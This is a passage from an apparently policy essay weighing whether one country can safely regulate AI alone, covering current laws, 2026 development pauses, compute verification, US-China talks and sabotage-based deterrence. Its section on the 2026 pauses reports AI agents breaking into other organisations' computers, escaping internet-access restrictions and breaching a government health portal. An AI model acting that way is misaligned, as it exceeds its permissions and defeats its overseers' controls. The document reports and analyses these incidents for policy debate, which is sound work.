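A defender of premise 4 can still argue that regulation slows developers in ways Abiri's examples don't cover. The people who best understand a new model are often the ones who have to test it and write the report. Evaluations use chips that could otherwise train the next model. Uncertainty about a rule can cause more delay than the rule itself, because a company that doesn't know what a regulator will accept may wait for its lawyers. Small delays also add up, so ten laws that each added nine days would together add three months.

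Each month of delay may also come to matter more. If AI takes over much of AI research and progress speeds up tenfold, a month's delay would lose as much progress as ten months' delay at the old pace. The leader's head start would still shrink by only a month, but its rival would be much closer in ability than without the delay. This is the strongest version of the argument against regulating alone, because it applies even to a rule that requires only a short test. The same reasoning also favors rules that prevent accidents, since a breach that stopped a laboratory for two months would lose it twenty months of progress at the old pace.

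All this makes it likely that safety rules cause some delay, but it doesn't make a six-month delay likely. The length of the delay depends on whether a rule can stop work, how quickly the regulator must respond, and whether developers have to wait for the response.

### What the current laws require

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models against theft. It doesn't require them to get permission before training. Its duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them to December 2027 and August 2028, evidently because the EU was worried about the burden. The Act's heaviest duties mostly concern finished products,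 so even the original dates would have done little to slow work on more powerful models.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army can therefore buy AI that the Act would ban for civilian use, which answers part of the objection that regulation weakens the regulator's military. But the Act can still affect military AI, because armies increasingly use versions of commercial models, and the civilian rules apply to those models' developers.

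California's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days. Its heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An Illinois law prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and requires them to disclose its use in decisions such as hiring, so it barely affects the companies training the most powerful models.

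None of these laws makes the developer of a general-purpose model wait for a licence or limits how large a model it may train. They probably shorten the American lead directly by days or weeks. California also requires companies' plans to cover how they protect unreleased models from theft, so its law might lengthen the lead slightly. An opponent could still reasonably worry about what the states will add next, or about fifty states each requiring a different report, but these worries support having one national law at least as much as they support having no law.

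Large markets seem to export some of their rules, but mainly to friendly countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, while Meta refused. No leading Chinese developer was among the initial signatories. American companies have valuable European customers, and a company that writes a safety plan for the EU can reuse most of it in California. A Chinese company that mostly serves China has less to lose by ignoring EU rules. So the export of rules may reduce the burden of complying with several laws, but it does little to constrain the rival in premise 3.

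On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the main American developers all accepted the same terms, complying does not put any of them behind the others. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that fell behind could stop complying. The administration also has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber abilities of some closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework does not yet cover open models, which are the hardest to control after release.

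### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work after discovering that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access, and the company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

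Their rivals did not wait. DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, during OpenAI's first pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and Anthropic itself released new models on 1 and 22 September. Meta did delay one of its models, and Mark Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety and security concerns.

The Chinese companies had not caught up by late November. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index of model ability with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Nearly all the leading Western developers scored between the two. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models, and the United States had tightened access to chips, so the gap cannot be credited to the pauses. But the pauses do show that leading companies can stop some of their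 work for weeks without quickly losing the national lead.

That does not show that a long pause would be safe. Two weeks is about 8 per cent of a six-month lead. Each company also kept doing other work, and OpenAI's pause did not stop Anthropic. A company that pauses faces a more immediate risk from domestic competitors than from foreign ones, so it has reason to want a rule that applies to all domestic companies.

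### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends on a country later "cashing in" part of its lead to make its systems safe. Amodei used the same logic when he called for a slowdown. Qian quotes him as warning that if democracies slow by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

The argument's arithmetic is sound. A country that is seven months ahead and wants to keep three months in reserve can use four for safety. But a single company can't use the country's lead without falling behind its domestic rivals. Suppose the best American company is seven months ahead of China but only one month ahead of the next American company. If it alone stops for four months, it loses first place at home after one. If a law makes all the American companies stop, they can use the full four months and keep their relative positions. Aschenbrenner's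 argument for racing therefore leads to unilateral regulation just when the lead is supposed to become useful.

Anthropic, for example, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a sensible policy for a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals. But the leading American companies are so close together that Anthropic would rarely have such a lead, so the new policy protects the public much less than the old pledge did. Anthropic's partial pause in August shows that it will still stop some work after a breach.

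It is also hard to know what a country could achieve with four months. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI knew which gaps its agents had escaped through and could test whether it had closed them. Nobody knows which repairs would make a superintelligence safe. Aschenbrenner hopes AI systems can do much of the research on controlling more powerful ones. If that works, a pause would be most useful once those systems are good enough to help but not yet dangerous, so a country would want to save its lead until then. If it doesn't work, four months might achieve very little.

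How a country gained its lead also matters. If it skips two months of safety work to get two months further ahead, then uses those months for safety later, it has postponed the work without gaining any extra time for it. The delay could still be worthwhile, because researchers learn more from studying a dangerous model itself than from studying its weaker predecessors. But the country takes more risk in the meantime, and its government or investors may later prefer to keep the lead rather than use it for safety. Export controls and protection against theft can lengthen a lead without delaying safety work, because they slow the rival.

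## Joint limits, verification and threats of sabotage

A country that is ahead can slow down to work on safety only until its rival catches up, unless the rival slows down too. Premise 5 of the arms-race argument is that states cannot agree on and verify a joint limit in time. This could be true even if both governments wanted a limit, because neither would accept one if a cheater could win before the other side noticed and responded.

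### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI start with chips, because satellites can't photograph algorithms. Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make and which use a great deal of electricity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and Barnett, 2024) compares ten ways of checking compliance, from satellite images and customs records to inspections of chip factories. The table covers the main options.

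| What to check | How | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Count them at the factory and register each sale | Smuggled chips and chips sold before counting began |
| Location of chips | Time their replies to a signal | Disconnected chips, and what any chip is doing |
| Power use | Grid records and satellite images of heat | Small sites, or sites hidden inside factories |
| Data centres | Send inspectors and attach monitoring devices | Sites that nobody has declared |
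| Training runs | Keep records and repeat parts of a run | Runs on unregistered chips |
| Employees | Interview them and protect whistleblowers | Small teams, and people too frightened to talk |

Counting chips is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. But many chips are already unaccounted for. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. China also makes its own chips, so a count would need inspectors in Chinese factories.

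To locate a chip, a server sends it a signal and times the response. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go there and back, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the response to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that works roughly like this and can show which country a chip is in, though often not which building.

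Inspectors at a data centre would want to know whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Training one model on thousands of chips requires the chips to exchange data constantly, and a device attached to the network cables could detect that traffic. But the difference is becoming less clear, because much of today's training consists of letting a model attempt problems, which looks a lot like ordinary use, and rewarding its successes.

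Training records could help inspectors verify a joint limit. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it is working on, while the developer keeps a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, ask the developer to account for the fingerprints, and repeat parts of the training to check whether the results match.

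Inspectors wouldn't have to examine many chips. If 1 per cent of a country's registered chips were working on a forbidden model, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But if the country did the forbidden work on chips it had never registered, inspectors would find nothing, however many registered chips they sampled.

Whistleblowers are the best hope of finding an undeclared site. If 500 people know about it and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of telling an outsider in a given year, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of them will do so that year. That figure is probably much too optimistic for a dictatorship. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet the West had no firm evidence of it until a defector provided some in 1989. As AI takes over more research, fewer people will need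 to know about a secret project.

### Secret sites and better algorithms

The importance of a secret site depends on its size. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a government hides 10,000 chips in a factory, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The site would use about 14 megawatts, which might not attract attention in an industrial area, but it would take four years to train the model. A site with 100,000 chips could train it in under five months, but would need about 140 megawatts and be much harder to hide.

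Better algorithms would make the small site more dangerous. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years at that rate, training the dangerous model would take an eighth as many operations, and the 10,000 hidden chips could do it in six months.

A fixed cap on computing power therefore offers less protection every year. Governments could keep lowering it, but then they would have to monitor more and more computers. They could also restrict research into better algorithms, but such research is even harder to police because it may need only a few people and a modest number of chips. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would do both. It would require states to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a cluster costs about as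 much as a house, so inspectors would have to visit many universities and small companies.

### Sacks's objection

Sacks thinks that Soviet promises about nuclear weapons could be checked but that Chinese promises about AI could not be. But nuclear verification was also quite limited at first. The 1972 agreement between the superpowers restricted missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads, which they couldn't. Negotiators can likewise limit the parts of AI development that outsiders can see.

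The most detailed technical reply is a RAND report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025), which finds that states could eventually use six largely independent layers of verification. One layer uses security features built into chips, two use different kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A state that cheated would have to defeat every layer that applied to its project. But Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

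Sacks is right that the United States couldn't verify a strict cap on training today, but he hasn't shown that it never could. Counting new chips and interviewing employees could start fairly soon after an agreement, whereas chips with new security features would take years to replace the old ones. If superintelligence is two years away, much of the verification technology will probably be too late, but ten years would give governments time to build and test it if they start now.

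Governments would also have to let inspectors in. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but not so much that it exposes a state's other secrets and weaknesses. This is a serious problem for AI because the same data centre may serve banks, spies and the army. Khrushchev refused inspections partly because he was behind, but Trump has cited being ahead as a reason not to open up. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

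### Amodei's essay and the objections to it

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and on 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed with the general idea and promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too.

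Evaluators who work inside a company could see things that satellites and power meters can't detect, such as how much of the company's research is done by AI. They could also give Beijing some evidence that an American slowdown was real, if Beijing trusted them and the companies let them report what they saw. Chinese companies would have to admit equivalent evaluators to give Washington the same kind of evidence about a Chinese slowdown.

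Sacks replied the next day by telling the companies to "go ahead". According to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic were setting the frontier and didn't need new rules to slow down. He thought they wanted to avoid being sued over cyberattacks, and that demanding regulation first would show they were trying to protect their market position. He added that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

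His reply is hard to reconcile with his warning in June that overregulation could cost the United States a lead of six to nine months. A voluntary slowdown by the two leading companies would use up that lead as quickly as a compulsory one. He may have doubted that they would slow down, or he may have expected other American companies to take their place. Neither company wants to slow down alone because a competitor could take its place.

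Chinese officials and commentators object that a slowdown would lock in the American lead. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries halve their pace. China is still behind by the same amount of work, but that work now takes twice as long, so the American lead grows from six months to twelve.

A common ceiling has the opposite effect. If both countries agreed not to exceed today's best American model, China would catch up in six months and the American lead would disappear. The two governments could therefore sincerely want a joint limit and still fail to agree on its form. They could compromise by fixing a permanent ratio, as the naval powers did in 1922, or by setting the ceiling somewhat above the best current model, so that the United States would reach it first and stop while China caught up.

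Amodei's position was worse for China than an equal slowdown, because he also wanted to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said in May that she wanted both sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. She was objecting to unequal terms, so China might still accept cooperation on more equal ones.

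### Rules that depend on what a rival does

Conditional regulation ties a country's limits to its rival's conduct. A rule can take effect now and lapse if the rival exceeds the same limit, or it can take effect only once the rival adopts an equivalent rule. The second kind leaves the country no more exposed than before, but if both countries pass such laws, neither law may ever take effect. A rule that starts immediately avoids this deadlock, though the rival might gain some advantage before anyone notices it is cheating.

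States have used such conditions before. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited new battleships to 14-inch guns, but allowed 16-inch guns if Japan stayed out. Japan did, and the United States fitted the bigger guns to its new ships.

An AI law needs a condition officials can measure. "If China races" would be a poor condition, since opponents of the law would say China was already racing. The law could instead set the domestic cap at, say, three times the largest training run intelligence agencies had found in China. American companies could keep some of their lead, and the cap would rise automatically as Chinese companies trained larger models. But the cap would depend on the agencies' estimates, which American companies would want to push upwards.

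False alarms are another danger. If the agencies check every three months and have a 5 per cent chance each time of wrongly reporting a violation, there is a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over three years. That would end the limit for no reason and might start the race it was meant to prevent. If the law lapsed only after two false alarms in a row, the chance would be under 3 per cent, provided that the errors were independent. But the country would then respond to real cheating three months later, which is acceptable only if the cheater can't win in that time.

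### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement, but that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then stopped for two years.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors, such as terrorists, and expected talks within four to eight weeks. The first round took place about four months later, in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At those meetings, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, and the two sides left chip controls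 out of it, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

At a summit in Washington a few days later, the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel and hold further talks by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they didn't make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump told reporters on the last day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

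The channel could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worries that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The Hugging Face break-in makes this fear realistic. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether the US government had sent it.

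Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Without them, the US government might not learn of an incident until the company chose to report it. California's law allows 15 days for most reports, which is too slow for a hotline. A national reporting law would therefore be useful even if China had no equivalent, and it would also make the joint arrangement work. Opposing such a law because China hasn't passed one obstructs the cooperation that is supposed to come first.

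Bessent promised something more ambitious on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Abiri similarly wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. China's foreign ministry said only that AI should stay under human control and mentioned no specific limits on military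 systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

Keeping humans in charge of military AI is a sensible principle, but nobody could verify it. A missile launch looks the same from outside whether an officer spent an hour on the decision or automatically approved a computer's recommendation. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement can survive without monitoring for now because each army has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war. Those reasons will weaken if machines make decisions much faster than officers can.

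The governments scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In the two and a half years of diplomacy up to then, they had agreed on a hotline and some principles about human control, but not on any limit to what either could build. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel reported by VOA that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He thought China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which makes a limit harder to negotiate. So far, the record supports premise 5 for a cap on training, but the two governments have already begun to contradict it on incident reports and shared testing methods.

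### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

Suppose China learns that an American project is close to superintelligence. The project might let the United States dominate China if it succeeds, or cause a disaster that destroys both countries if the Americans lose control of it. China is better off stopping the project in either case, so it threatens to sabotage it. The United States knows this and doesn't try to build superintelligence. The same reasoning restrains China, because the United States would sabotage a Chinese project.

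A state that wanted to stop a project could take increasingly drastic steps:

1. It spies on the project to find out how far it has got.
2. It sabotages the work secretly, for example by having hackers or employees corrupt the training data or the model.
3. It openly launches cyberattacks on the data centre's power supply or cooling.
4. It bombs the data centre.
5. It threatens other targets or starts a wider conflict.

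Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary, because the earlier steps are so effective. They believe MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. AI companies have thousands of employees and poor security, so foreign spies can learn a lot about their plans. Data centres are large, easy to find and full of delicate equipment, and moving them underground would take years. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments make the threat more stable by explaining in advance what they would do and building data centres away from cities.

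One of the three, Alexandr Wang, is now Meta's chief AI officer and runs the kind of project that MAIM is supposed to deter. In a November essay quoted by VOA, he wrote that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are.

### Seeing a rival's progress

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in 2025 that a state would find it much harder to tell when a rival was about to build superintelligence. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not a breakthrough in algorithms. OpenAI had full access to its own systems and still took weeks to understand what its agents were doing before the Hugging Face attack, so a foreign intelligence service might well miss something important.

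Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) by arguing that states don't need perfect information, since a large project is hard to keep secret and a rival that isn't sure whether it has been detected may still be deterred. They are right that uncertainty can deter, but it can also lead a state to attack a harmless project, or to wait too long in the hope that the evidence is wrong.

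A threat also needs a red line, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and rapidly produce better successors. That is probably the right danger to worry about, but it may have no obvious starting point. Companies are gradually handing research over to AI, and Z.AI has said that it will spend two years on systems that can improve themselves. People could disagree about whether that work has already crossed the line or will cross it next year.

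David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that MAIM needs earlier and clearer red lines, because a state that waits until recursion has started may not have time to respond. A breach of a limit on the size of training runs would be much easier to detect. But a state that threatened to sabotage any run above a certain size would be threatening ordinary companies long before they had built anything dangerous, and its rival might not believe the threat.

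### Attacking a nuclear power

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to respond to an attack, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, in peacetime, because of something its rival might be about to build. The rival might respond by attacking the attacker's data centres, satellites or cities.

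A simple calculation shows how difficult the decision would be. Let *q* be the chance that the rival's project will end in domination or disaster if nobody stops it, *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and *e* the chance that sabotage would lead to a nuclear war. If a nuclear war would be as bad as the outcome that sabotage prevents, the attack is worthwhile only if

*q* × *s* > *e*

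If sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of working and a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, the state should attack only if *q* is above 4 per cent. Governments that can't agree whether a rival is close to superintelligence could easily disagree about whether *q* is 1 per cent or 20 per cent. Secret cyberattacks would carry less risk of war than bombing, so a lower *q* would justify them, but they may also be less likely to work.

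The United States faced a similar decision when China was building its first atomic bomb. In 1963 Kennedy instructed Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would take part in, or at least accept, action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the next month. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so attacking it would have been much less dangerous than attacking a nuclear power today.

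That case counts against the claim that states will reliably sabotage a rival's most dangerous project. A defender of MAIM can reply that a few atomic bombs would not have given China control of the world, so the United States had less reason to attack. This is true, but it makes MAIM depend on premise 1, because a government will risk nuclear war to stop superintelligence only if it is convinced that superintelligence would bring domination or disaster.

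Trump's behaviour also makes it hard to believe that MAIM already restrains anyone. On 20 November he said that the United States led China and that "Whoever wins SI wins" (SI is "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI), according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he expected China to sabotage the leader, he would have good reason not to boast about leading a winner-take-all race. He may not have thought about the threat, or he may not believe that superintelligence is close, but in either case the threat isn't influencing him.

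Even successful sabotage may only cause a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger, secret programme. An AI company can keep copies of its models in several places and rent other computers, so an attacker might have to strike repeatedly, risking war each time.

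### Threats and inspections together

Threats of sabotage could make a joint limit harder to verify. A government that expects an attack on its data centres will want to hide them, bury them or mix them with civilian buildings, all of which would hinder inspectors. Detailed chip registers would also help an enemy choose targets.

Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as a reason to negotiate. A country that worries its rival might bomb a data centre by mistake may let inspectors confirm that nothing forbidden is happening there. But governments could also open their commercial data centres and hide their military ones, and inspectors would then miss any forbidden work at the hidden sites.

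If MAIM's threat of sabotage works, a rival can't safely race to superintelligence even when a country holds its own companies back, so regulating alone is much less dangerous than the arms-race argument supposes. The country could limit training at home and rely on its ability to sabotage a rival that went too far. If the threat doesn't work, the country loses that protection and still has to detect a secret project before it is too late.
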